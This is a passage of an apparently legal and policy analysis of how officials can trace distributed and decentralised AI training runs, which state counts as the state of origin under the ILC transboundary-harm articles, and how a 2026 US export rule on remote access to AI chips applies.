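Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties contribute computing power and how many places it is in. In what they call **centralised training**, one party supplies computing power in one place, as xAI did for Grok 3. In **distributed training**, one party uses several sites, and a central organisation coordinates data centres that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In **decentralised training**, a community supplies computing power from many places without a central organisation coordinating it, as with INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect. They had no example of the fourth combination, many parties in one place.

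Other writers use the words differently. Epoch AI, for instance, calls a single company's training run across several of its own data centres "decentralized". An official who reads that a run was decentralised should check who coordinated it before giving up on finding a responsible company.

Three reports give an idea of current practice. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a test by Google DeepMind, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Covenant AI, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Pluralis Research.

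| Run | Parameters | Sites or participants | Countries | Who decides which machines take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four regions | United States | Google |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70 over the whole run, about 17 at a time | Not identifiable from the participants' blockchain IDs | A validator program that scores each contribution |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors' machines over 40 days | A public dashboard shows how the machines are spread geographically | An admission service that Pluralis runs |

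### Several sites under one company

Large companies already spread training over several sites. Epoch AI reports that Google split its Gemini 2.5 run across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, collects similar statements from the companies, including a remark in an OpenAI paper that a single job may use several data centres "in the same grid", which would usually put them in the same country or neighbouring ones.

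None of these is a frontier run known to have crossed a national border. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the sites OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5 are not public. Scott Guthrie of Microsoft has said his company can combine data centres "around the world" for a single customer's training job, so an official should still ask the developer for a full list of sites.

Decoupled DiLoCo makes the question of who can stop a run harder. In conventional training, thousands of chips take every step together, and one failure can stall them all. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out an alternative:

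1. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data.
2. A central program, the synchroniser, regularly collects part of each copy and works out how far it has moved from the last shared version.
3. The synchroniser combines these changes into a new shared version and sends it back.
4. It waits for only a minimum number of groups and leaves out any that are late or offline.

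If each group is in a different country, a host state that disconnects its data centre ends only its own part in the training. The other groups carry on unless fewer than the minimum number remain. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent hardware failures, a run divided among four groups kept going 99% of the time. Whoever runs the synchroniser has far more power over the run than a single host state. The synchroniser's location therefore belongs on the official's list, although a developer can spread it over several machines too.

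The method also produces a record of how much training each group does. The synchroniser weights each group's changes by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the group has processed, multiplied by the number it processed per step. To calculate these weights, it needs regular reports from every group. If the developer keeps those reports, an official can ask for them and see how much of the training each country hosted.

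A training run spread across distant data centres may leave few traces in planning records. Douillard reports that training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions needed connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing links between data centres can provide roughly that much, so the developer would not have to apply for permission to lay a new cable. However, the model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the runs with millions of chips were simulations.

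### Many contributors

Decentralised training would be much harder for an official to trace, but it is still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralised models had used about a thousandth of the computation of the frontier models of the time. Decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

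Covenant-72B fits that estimate. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for xAI's Grok 4. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, compares the model to a standard language model of 2023 or 2024. A government worried about frontier models should therefore look first at large companies and their data centres.

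The Covenant run shows what an official would face if such networks grew. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable hardware join, and they counted participants by their ID numbers on a blockchain called Bittensor. An ID can change owners, so their total of 70 is a minimum. Every participant held a complete copy of the model during training, so the weights were in every country where a participant had machines.

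There were still some leads. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which means a data centre server rather than a home computer. Participants exchanged updates through storage accounts with Cloudflare, an American company. Its customer records might identify people whom the blockchain does not, although an account holder's address may not be where the chips are.

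The Pluralis-8B training run used mostly consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each contributor only one. They write that no single party ever has the full weights, but an official should check that claim because Pluralis also hosted the service that saved copies of the model during the run.

They also write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the system, but Pluralis decided which machines could join. Its admission service checked each machine, assigned it a stage, and issued a short-lived credential, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew the credential. Another program recorded which machines were present over time. Pluralis therefore had much of the information an official would want, and it could probably have ended the run by no longer renewing credentials.

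Kryś and colleagues describe two ways a distributed training network can remain centralised. A single server may merge the model updates, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. As of 2025, they knew of no fully decentralised training system. An official faced with a supposedly leaderless run should look for whoever operates the server or assigns and monitors the work.

The party that controls a training run may not be the developer. In April 2026 Covenant AI, a model developer, left the Bittensor network, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare claimed that Steeves had, on his own, suspended the network's payments to Covenant's projects and shut down parts of their infrastructure. Dare is a party to the dispute, and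 Steeves replied publicly without addressing the claims. If the claims are true, someone outside Covenant could have cut off the payments that kept participants in its training run. An official should therefore ask who controls the payments and the network's software, as well as who wrote the training code.

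## Choosing between the host state and the developer's home state

An official who has located the chips and the people who direct their use will often find them in different countries. In the hypothetical case, the chips run in Malaysia, while the engineers and executives who decide how to use them are in China. Malaysia could argue that it only hosts the building, and China could argue that nothing dangerous is happening on Chinese territory.

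The choice matters because the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) put the duties to assess and warn on the state of origin. The commentary encourages other governments that could help to cooperate but places no legal obligation on them. If Malaysia alone is the state of origin, China may know exactly what the model can do and still have no duty under the articles to warn anyone.

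### The order of the tests

In its commentary on article 1, the Commission worked through the possible links between an activity and a state. An official can turn them into four questions:

1. Does the activity take place on a state's territory? If so, that state must normally carry out the duties of prevention.
2. Does international law oblige that state to accept limits on its authority in favour of another state? If so, the duties may fall on the other state.
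3. If the activity is on nobody's territory, for instance on the high seas or in outer space, which state has legal authority over it?
4. Does a state hold power over the place without a legal right to it, as an unlawful occupier does?

For a data centre on land, the first question is usually enough to identify the state of origin. The Commission treated territory as "conclusive evidence of jurisdiction", which means other evidence cannot rebut it. Malaysia could not escape its duties by proving that every command came from China, or that the lease kept Malaysian officials out of the server room. If China also claims authority over the training run, the territorial claim prevails.

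The International Law Commission explained in a 1998 draft of the commentary that it named territory because it was unclear how far a state may regulate activities outside its borders. For example, Malaysia's right to regulate a building in Malaysia is beyond dispute, but China's right to regulate what happens inside that building is easier to challenge. This argument rests on legal certainty and does not assume that the host understands the activity best. With AI, the host often won't.

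According to the International Law Commission's *Fifty-third Session (2001)*, the same explanation appears in its June 2001 draft but not in the final commentary, which the Commission adopted between 30 July and 3 August. The rule stayed the same in both versions.

Another change from the 1998 draft affects whether the articles cover the misuse of AI. The draft required harm to follow "in response to a natural law" and not from an intervening policy decision. The final commentary omits both phrases, but it keeps the example of stockpiled weapons and still requires the harm to flow from the activity's physical quality. One can therefore still object that the articles don't cover misuse, but the text supports that objection less explicitly.

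### Foreign ships

Under the law of the sea, a state has to let foreign ships pass peacefully through its coastal waters, a right called innocent passage. If a passing ship causes significant harm to another country, the International Law Commission places the duties on the flag state, where the ship is registered, not on the coastal state.

International law does not oblige Malaysia to let the developer in or to leave it alone, so the developer's rented servers are not comparable to a passing ship. Malaysia may inspect the cluster, set conditions or refuse permission. The exception is for legal limits, so it does not cover a practical difficulty such as a shortage of AI specialists in Malaysia's ministries.

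The rules for ships would matter directly if a developer put its chips on a ship. A ship on the high seas has no host state, so the flag state would be the obvious state of origin. The developer could then choose its state of origin by choosing where to register the ship, which is much easier than moving a data center.

### Control by a state and control by a company

The International Law Commission used "control" to mean power that a state itself exercises without legal title, as South Africa did in Namibia. The International Court of Justice based South Africa's liability on "[p]hysical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". A Chinese developer that sends commands to rented machines in Malaysia does not give China physical control of any part of Malaysia. Lawyers for an affected state might argue that China controls the training run because a Chinese company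 can stop it, but this confuses the company's control with the state's.

The position would change if a foreign government took over the data centre. The International Law Commission's 1998 draft commentary dealt with short interventions of this sort. It would have put the duties on the state in control if the territorial state could show that another state had "effectively ousted" it from exercising its authority. The final commentary omits this passage, but it is still a sensible guide to what a host should have to prove. Malaysia would need to show that another state had prevented it from governing the site, not just that it had never tried to.

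### What "planned" means

The definition in article 2 refers to activities that "are planned or are carried out" in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. A lawyer who wanted to hold China responsible could argue that "planned" refers to where people do the planning. The executives planned the run at their headquarters in China, so on this reading China would be a state of origin on the same territorial basis as Malaysia.

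The grammar allows this reading, and there is also a practical argument for it. The developer's home state may hear about a project long before the host state does, so it could give an earlier and more useful warning.

The other reading is that "planned" means only "not yet begun". On this view, an activity planned in Malaysia's territory is one that somebody intends to carry out there. The word is needed because the state has to assess the risk and notify others before it gives permission, when there is no activity yet.

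The drafting history supports the second reading. In 1998 and July 2000, the definition said only "carried out". But the International Law Commission's 2000 draft already used "planned or carried out" in another article on what a state can do if it suspects a danger abroad and nobody has notified it. There the phrase most naturally covers projects that have not started as well as those that have. The final definition uses the same phrase, probably to match that article. The final commentary does not explain the addition, which would be strange if the Commission had meant to make every headquarters state a state of origin.

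The rest of the final text points the same way:

- The International Law Commission's own comment on the definition restates it without "planned".
- Article 6 requires a state to authorise activities "carried out" in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. If planning were China's only link, this article would not tell it to require a permit. The assessment and the notice are both steps towards a decision on that permit, so China would have the title of state of origin and no procedure to follow.
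- The commentary on notification calls an activity "planned" when it is still waiting for permission.

The Institute of International Law's more recent resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), uses a clearer word for the same contrast in the phrase "proposed or existing activities". "Proposed" clearly describes the stage an activity has reached rather than the place where someone proposed it.

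Reading "planned" to refer to where the planning happens would also have odd results. If an engineering firm in Paris designed a dam for Laos, France would become a territorial state of origin for the dam. A training run planned on a video call between people in four countries would have four more states of origin. The rule that territory prevails would not help choose between them, because each would have a territorial claim.

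An official should therefore not name China as a state of origin merely because the developer has its headquarters there.

### Two better arguments for including the home state

China's lawyers would still have to answer the argument that the engineers in China may be carrying out the training remotely as well as planning it, since they start, watch and correct the run from there. The Commission's examples do not settle this, because they are reservoirs, factories and weapons depots, where the people and the hazard are usually in the same place.

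The requirement of physical consequences favours Malaysia as the state of origin, since the chips perform the calculations there. But the argument for China gets stronger as more of the system moves to China. Storing a copy of the model on a server in China is an activity on Chinese territory, and so is running a program there that combines updates from several data centres.

The other argument relies on jurisdiction. International law generally lets a state regulate its nationals abroad, including companies incorporated in that state, so China has a claim to jurisdiction over the developer's work in Malaysia.

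According to the International Law Commission's commentary, territory prevails "in cases of competing jurisdictions". Under a strict interpretation, Malaysia's claim displaces China's, so only Malaysia has duties. Under a milder interpretation, territory prevails only when the two governments' orders conflict. If Malaysia orders the run to stop and China orders it to continue, Malaysia's order counts, but as long as their orders are compatible, both states have duties.

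The Commission gave some support to the milder view three paragraphs later, when it said that states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply with the articles, jointly when appropriate. If a territorial claim always excluded every other state, that sentence would apply on land only where an activity crosses a border.

The Commission's earlier drafts give a reason for caution. In the 1998 draft, the paragraph just before the one on concurrent jurisdiction was about coastal waters and the economic zones beyond them, where different states hold different powers that "are not incompatible". The Commission may therefore have had mainly the sea in mind. It dropped that paragraph from the final text, where it said that article 1 does not settle all conflicts of jurisdiction. There is a respectable legal argument that China is a second state of origin, but China could dispute it on respectable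 grounds.

### What each government can do

The host state can physically control the hazard without another government's help. Malaysian officials can enter the building, read the electricity meters, order the operator to suspend the customer and, if necessary, cut the power. Under article 6, a state of origin must act when an operator breaks the terms of its permit, and can go as far as ending the permit.

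Choosing the host state also gives the affected states a definite government to deal with. The Trail Smelter arbitration concerned fumes from a smelter in Canada that had damaged land in the American state of Washington. The tribunal held that Canada had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct complied with Canada's international obligations. The United States could take its complaint to the Canadian government without having to establish who made the company's decisions.

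With AI, a location is often easier to find than a decision-maker, because many public sources do not name a data centre's operator.

Governments' own claims over AI infrastructure also support holding the host state to its duties. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. Kurosaki also describes a growing group of states, led by France and the African Union, which hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory violates its sovereignty. He writes about protection against foreign spies and does not discuss the state of origin. But a government that claims authority over a data centre when foreigners break into it will find it awkward to disclaim that authority when activity there causes harm abroad.

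The home state's advantage is its power over the people who understand the project and make decisions about it. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, Chinese officials can question the executives, demand the results of safety tests and forbid the company to release the model. If the company moves the training run to Indonesia, Malaysia loses its power over the run, but China can still give the company orders.

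A host state acting alone may send an incomplete warning. Article 8 requires the state of origin to pass on the "available" technical information, which the International Law Commission limited to information developed in relation to the activity. If Malaysia has the building plans and the developer has kept the test results in China, the affected states could receive a notice with details of the cluster's electricity use and almost no information about what the model might do.

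Article 14's protection of secrets makes this worse. It lets a state of origin withhold information vital to *its own* national security. If Malaysia is the only state of origin, it could still protect the developer's industrial secrets, but this wording would not let it withhold information because China considers it sensitive. China would then have a good reason not to share with Malaysia anything it did not want others to see.

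The choice of state also affects whose gains are counted. Under the International Law Commission's 2000 draft, the states concerned were to weigh the activity's advantages for the state of origin against the possible harm to others. If only Malaysia counts as the state of origin, the calculation includes Malaysian jobs and electricity sales but leaves out the developer's profits in China. The states were also to consider how far the state of origin and the affected states were willing to share the costs of prevention. A home state outside the procedure would keep most of the benefit without being asked to pay any of those costs.

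But the home state cannot replace the host, because Chinese inspectors may not enter a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent. Examining the servers over the internet without permission would also be unlawful under the position that Kurosaki attributes to France and the African Union. He reports that Britain does not accept this rule and that the United States has avoided a clear position. Whichever view is right, the safer option for China is to order the developer to hand over its records, though a dishonest developer can defeat the order by hiding its work.

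Neither government is neutral, since the host wants the investment and the home state may want its company to win a commercial or military race. The case for starting with the host is stronger, because the legal text puts territory first and the host can physically stop the run. The official should still ask the home state for the facts, whatever that state's formal status.

### The host that does not know

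Malaysia's best objection is that it can't warn other states about something it doesn't know, and it may not know what its tenants are doing. A data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one that stores photographs or serves a bank. The tenant is a customer of the Singaporean operator and may never have had any contact with Malaysia.

In its commentary on article 6, the International Law Commission explains that because a state must require prior authorisation for activities that may carry a significant risk, it must also find out whether any are taking place on its territory. Due diligence includes reasonable efforts to learn the relevant facts and act on them in time, and a host state has not made that effort if it has never asked data centre operators about their largest customers.

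This need not mean watching every server. Where private companies carry out the activity, the Commission limited the state's duty to setting up suitable rules and applying them. It does not have to take part in operations, and it does not have to demand a risk assessment for every activity in the country. A Malaysian rule could work as follows:

1. The operator tells the government when one customer reserves more than a set amount of computing power.
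2. The customer states whether it will train a model and who directs the work.
3. If the planned run is above a second threshold, the developer provides its risk assessment and agrees to hand over test results during training.
4. If the developer refuses, the government does not permit the run.

In the fourth step, Malaysia can make the information a condition of using the cluster, so it does not need the power to compel anyone in China. It can set up the system before any run is proposed. The Commission expected the operator to bear the costs of prevention as far as it is responsible for the operation, while the government would pay for its own staff and monitoring. If the government lacks the expertise to read the test results, article 4 directs it to seek help from a competent international organisation where necessary, though the article does not oblige any organisation to provide it.

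In the International Law Commission's 2000 debate, one speaker pointed out that a state of origin has a reason to assess risks badly, because it can go ahead without notifying or consulting other states if it finds no significant risk. According to the Commission's record, the speaker thought this gave states an incentive to do the opposite of what the draft was meant to achieve. That incentive would be strong for a host state competing with its neighbours for data centres.

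The other difficulty is that Article 6 extends the permit requirement to data centres that already exist. Pemmaraju warned that this could conflict with acquired rights and foreign investment and "could even lead to international claims". If Malaysia imposed new conditions on a cluster that the Singaporean company had already built, the company might demand compensation. Writing the conditions into the first permit would be cheaper.

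If a tenant lies to Malaysia even though Malaysia asked the right questions and checked the answers reasonably, Malaysia has probably met its duty. But that does not make the affected states any safer, and China may have known the truth. This is the strongest practical reason for giving the home state duties of its own.

### Rules that look beyond territory

Other statements of the duty of prevention give more support for including the home state, depending on their exact wording. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) sets out two formulas from the International Court of Justice. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that states must ensure that "activities within their jurisdiction or control" respect the environment of other states. A company's activity abroad can fall within this wording if its home state has authority over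 the company.

In its 2010 pulp-mills judgment, the International Court of Justice referred to activities in a state's territory "or in any area under its jurisdiction". If a Chinese company develops AI in Malaysia, China has authority over the company but not over any area of Malaysia, so under this wording China would not be the state of origin.

China would quote the 2010 judgment, and a state that wanted a warning from China would quote the 1996 opinion. The 2010 wording supports China less than it seems to, because the mills stood on Uruguay's side of the river and the Court had no reason to consider a company working abroad. Still, Brunnée and Schrijver read the Court's recent decisions as deriving the duties at stake here, to assess, notify and consult, from the diligence that a state owes *in its territory*.

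The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution (rapporteurs Brunnée and Schrijver) uses the broader formula throughout, requiring due diligence for all activities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". It does not mention territory separately, so it contains no rule giving the host state priority. States must adopt suitable rules for public and private operators and enforce them. They must also notify others of risks they learn about outside a formal assessment. This duty would apply to a home state whose officials learned of a dangerous test result from the developer.

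The resolution concerns harm to the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, so it does not apply directly to the Malaysian case. It also does not bind governments, because it was adopted by a learned society. It is still evidence that prominent lawyers no longer think a duty to notify has to start with the place where the activity happens.

Deep seabed mining is a closer model. It takes place outside every state's territory, and states sponsor the companies that do it. In a 2011 advisory opinion on the sponsoring states' responsibilities, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as an integral part of due diligence, as Brunnée and Schrijver report. A state can therefore have demanding duties over a company's work at a site outside its territory.

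The seabed has no host state, however, and without the sponsor there might be no government to supervise the mine. A data centre in Malaysia has a host state that could supervise it. Sponsorship is also a deliberate act by a government, whereas a company may be incorporated in a country whose government is unaware of it. The comparison would be much stronger if China had licensed the developer's foreign training run, paid for it or negotiated access to the cluster.

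Another approach is to consider how much influence a state has. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence depends on the circumstances, including the state's capacity to influence the events, as Brunnée and Schrijver note. China can exert considerable influence over a developer at home. But the case concerned the duty to prevent genocide, and influence helped to determine how much a state with that duty had to do. Treating influence alone as enough to make a state the state of origin of a hazardous activity would be a large step. The United States could influence the Malaysian cluster through chip exports, but whether that gives it any duty is a separate question.

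The Inter-American Court's 2017 test of authority or effective control could cover the home state more easily than the pulp-mills wording could, because a state that can order a developer to stop has some authority over the activity. China and Malaysia are outside the Inter-American system, and the opinion is about human rights, so for them it can only support an argument by analogy.

Under product rules, a state can regulate a model because a company sells it there, wherever the training took place. This gives a government power over foreign developers without tracing their data centres. But the place of sale is a poor test for the state of origin, because it identifies the countries where the customers are, and many of those will be affected states. The International Law Commission wanted to distinguish clearly between the state under whose authority an activity is conducted and the state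 that suffers from it. A market test would blur that distinction, and it would not cover a model that escaped during internal tests, before anyone had sold it.

### Foreign law on local soil

The territorial rule is harder to apply if the host state has agreed to give up some of its authority over the site. A *data embassy* is a set of servers that one state keeps on another's territory under an agreement that gives them some of the protection of an embassy. Governments can use one to keep a safe copy of public records. Suppose Malaysia and China signed a treaty extending the idea to AI, so that only Chinese law applied inside one hall of the data centre and Malaysian officials could not enter without permission.

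The land would still be Malaysian, as it is under an ordinary embassy, so Malaysia remains the obvious state of origin. But the ship exception is now a serious counterargument. The final commentary applies it where a state "has to accept limits to its territorial jurisdiction in favour of another State". The 1998 draft referred to a state that had to "yield jurisdiction", which suggests giving up more. Under the final wording, a partial limit might be enough, and a treaty that kept Malaysian inspectors out would be such a limit.

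There are two reasons to hesitate before treating Malaysia like a coastal state with a foreign ship passing through its waters. First, a coastal state has to allow innocent passage, but Malaysia would have chosen to sign the treaty. If signing were enough to remove its duties, any two states could make an agreement that left a third with no responsible state where the activity takes place. Second, the server hall stays in Malaysia and draws power from its grid every day, whereas a ship leaves.

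The choice should depend on which powers the host keeps. If Malaysia can still inspect for safety, suspend the power supply or require information before a large run, it should remain a state of origin. If the treaty removes all of these powers, China is the better choice for the state that must assess the risk and notify others. Malaysia should still be held responsible for handing over the hall without asking what it was for.

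The result would be the same if the Chinese government ran the servers itself, because the articles cover activities planned by states as well as by private companies. Pemmaraju told the International Law Commission in 2000 that the articles would extend to military activities that international law permits.

A host might also offer foreign customers the law of their home country through a domestic statute, without a treaty. The ship exception then fits poorly, because international law does not prevent the host from amending the statute. A private contract has even less effect. The operator and the developer may agree that English law governs their lease, but this does not give Britain authority over the training run.

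Governments that want such arrangements could avoid the argument by stating in the treaty which of them will assess and notify, and by publishing that part. Other states would then know whom to ask, but the choice would not bind them, because two states cannot give up the rights of a third.

### A developer that moves

Suppose the developer moves its headquarters from China to Singapore halfway through the run. If the host is the state of origin, Malaysia's duties stay the same because the chips have not moved. This stability is a considerable advantage of the territorial rule.

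A rule based on the home state would transfer the duty from China to Singapore on the day the company moved. The articles apply to activities "as carried out from time to time", so Singapore could not rely on the fact that China was the home state when training began. It would have to find out what the company was doing and decide whether there was a risk. China, which had followed the project from the start, would no longer have a duty to share what it knew. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, it would only be encouraged to cooperate.

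The company could also move only on paper, by registering a new parent in Singapore while leaving its engineers, executives and saved models in China. Singapore may then qualify as a home state because the parent is incorporated there, and China because it hosts the real headquarters. An official should ask which government can obtain the test results and make the company stop. While the saved models remain in China, China is the territorial state of origin for storing them, regardless of which state is the home state.

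China could close most of the gap by acting early. When a developer announces a move, the old home state can send the host and the new home state the risk assessment, the test results and the names of the people in charge. The host can make a change of parent company grounds for reviewing the permit. The articles require new permission for major changes that may increase or alter the risk, and a change of ownership might do that if it brought in people who meant to use the model differently.

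Developers can also avoid a strict host by renting elsewhere. The 2000 draft listed "the possibility of carrying out the activity elsewhere" among the factors for the states concerned to weigh in their consultations. Moving a chemical plant away from a river can protect the people downstream, but moving a training run from Malaysia to Indonesia does little for a country that fears an attack over the internet, and it may put the run under a less careful government. Affected states should be wary of accepting a move as a preventive measure.

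### The invented case

The answers differ from one activity to another, even though the developer is the same throughout.

| Activity | Territorial state of origin | Position of China |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the Malaysian cluster | Malaysia | Possible second state of origin, through its jurisdiction over the developer |
| Keeping a saved copy in China | China | Host and home state at once |
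| Testing an agent on the Malaysian cluster | Malaysia | Possible second state of origin; its engineers give the commands |
| Offering access through servers in a third country | The third country | Possible second state of origin, through its jurisdiction over the developer |

Before the cluster starts the training run, Malaysia should ask the Singaporean operator who the customer is and ask the developer for its risk assessment, and it should withhold permission until it has both. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Malaysia should notify the affected states. It can do so without first settling whether China is a second state of origin.

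Even on the narrowest reading of the articles, China has to deal with the saved copy on its own territory. If storing that copy carries a risk that the articles cover, China must assess the risk and notify the affected states itself. For the run in Malaysia, an affected state would do better to rely on China's authority over the company than on the word "planned". It could ask China for the test results when it writes to Malaysia.

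## Whether supplying chips or cloud services makes a state a state of origin

The hypothetical training run in Malaysia also depends on a Singaporean operator, an American chip designer and a Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Malaysia is still the obvious state of origin because the ILC tests put territory first. But each supplier state could have stopped the project, and may know things about it that Malaysia does not.

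### What each supplier state can stop

| Supplier state's position | Before the chips arrive | Once the chips are running |
|---|---|---|
| Home state of the cloud operator (Singapore) | Forbid its company to build the cluster or accept the customer | Order its company to suspend the customer, if Malaysian law allows it |
| State that licenses chip exports (United States) | Refuse the licence | Require a new licence for a new use, punish violations, block future shipments |
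| States that make chips or memory (Taiwan, South Korea) | Stop their factories from delivering | Block replacements and later orders |
| State that makes chipmaking equipment (the Netherlands) | Refuse to let a chip factory have the machines | Stop servicing of the factory's machines, which leaves finished chips unaffected |

A state that supplies chips loses most of its power over them at delivery, because an ordinary data centre chip runs without its maker's permission. A cloud operator's home state keeps more, because its company is still running the chips. The Netherlands is the furthest removed from training. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but a machine in Taiwan may print chips for many customers over many years, and the Dutch government has no practical way to link it to a particular training run.

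A country can hold several of these positions. The United States licenses exports, designs most of the chips, makes some of the equipment, and is home to companies that ran nearly half, by value, of the foreign data centre projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset. Under its *foreign direct product rule*, it also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, including many chips, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to ship chips straight to Malaysia.

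### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new licence requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule has two main parts, one about where the chips go and one about who uses them.

| | Shipments to five countries | Data centres that serve certain companies |
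|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Any foreign country |
| What requires a licence | Sending advanced chips there, or transferring them within the country, for any use | Supplying or using the chips to give companies from China, Macau or other listed countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" |
| Main exception | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports monthly | Systems that only rank or recommend commercial products, services or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement |

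*TPP*, or total processing performance, is the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate figure is the sum across all the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Running for three months at 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 0.5% of what Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, so any frontier training run for a Chinese company on American chips would be far above the threshold.

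The developer could not avoid the threshold by dividing the work between data centres, because the Bureau counts linked data centres together if they share work "as a unified whole", according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train models for companies from the listed countries, so hiring an intermediary would not help either. If a data centre operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

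The rule's text makes it effective on publication, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this happened on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* says the rule starts 90 days after publication, but that period applies only to data centres that were already serving customers covered by the rule. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but this does not delay the rule.

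The Straits Times also writes that the measures ban Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan or Samsung's in South Korea. The Bureau's own summary describes a narrower rule, which requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence and leaves some designers fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of countries, though the summary does not name it. An adviser on a data centre in the Gulf should check the list in the full text.

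### How the governments responded

China condemned the restrictions and promised to protect its interests. The other governments were more cautious. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to the affected companies. Brazil set up a task force to measure the effect, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). The same article reports that ABES, a Brazilian software association, complained that the exception for American-owned companies could create unequal competition.

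Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the rule and argued that the United States, as the producer, should vet the buyers and tell Malaysia who is bringing chips in (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A week later, the country's second finance minister said "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

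These responses don't settle whether the United States has the legal authority it claims. Malaysia has good commercial reasons to comply, because the Bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. A promise to comply is therefore weak evidence that Malaysia accepts American jurisdiction over its data centres.

### Jurisdiction over the chips or over the training

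The Bureau of Industry and Security prefers to present the rule as regulating only goods, in which case the rule does not show that the training run is under American jurisdiction. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing limits on shipments. The licence requirement depends on the chips, servers and related software and technology, so a developer that trained the same model on chips outside American export law would not need a licence under this rule.

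But the rule also applies when nobody ships anything. Suppose the chips arrived in Malaysia lawfully two years ago, and the Singaporean operator now replaces a local bank with the Chinese developer as its main customer. The chips do not move, and no American company does anything. The operator still needs an American licence, because the Bureau treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)".

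WilmerHale concludes that the Bureau appears to be regulating a service that non-American companies provide. The Bureau's own earlier guidance said that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether the Bureau has the statutory authority for the whole rule.

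The Bureau also claims that part of this was already illegal. Its 2023 rules banned exports "for an entity" based in China, and it now says the ban could cover chips installed elsewhere for a Chinese company to use remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim, noting that the rules never expressly mentioned computing sold as a service.

Two features bring the rule closer to regulating training itself. The Bureau says it wants to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, and the exception for recommendation systems depends on what the customer uses the computing for. But the rule has no test of what a finished model can do. An American company could build its own cluster in Malaysia and train an equally dangerous model there without a licence under either part, as long as its supplier filed the monthly reports.

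The origin of goods is a disputed basis for authority over people abroad. In 1982 the United States applied its export controls to foreign companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave the United States no authority over the foreigners who held them. Malaysia could raise the same objection if the United States claimed authority over people in Malaysia because they use American chips.

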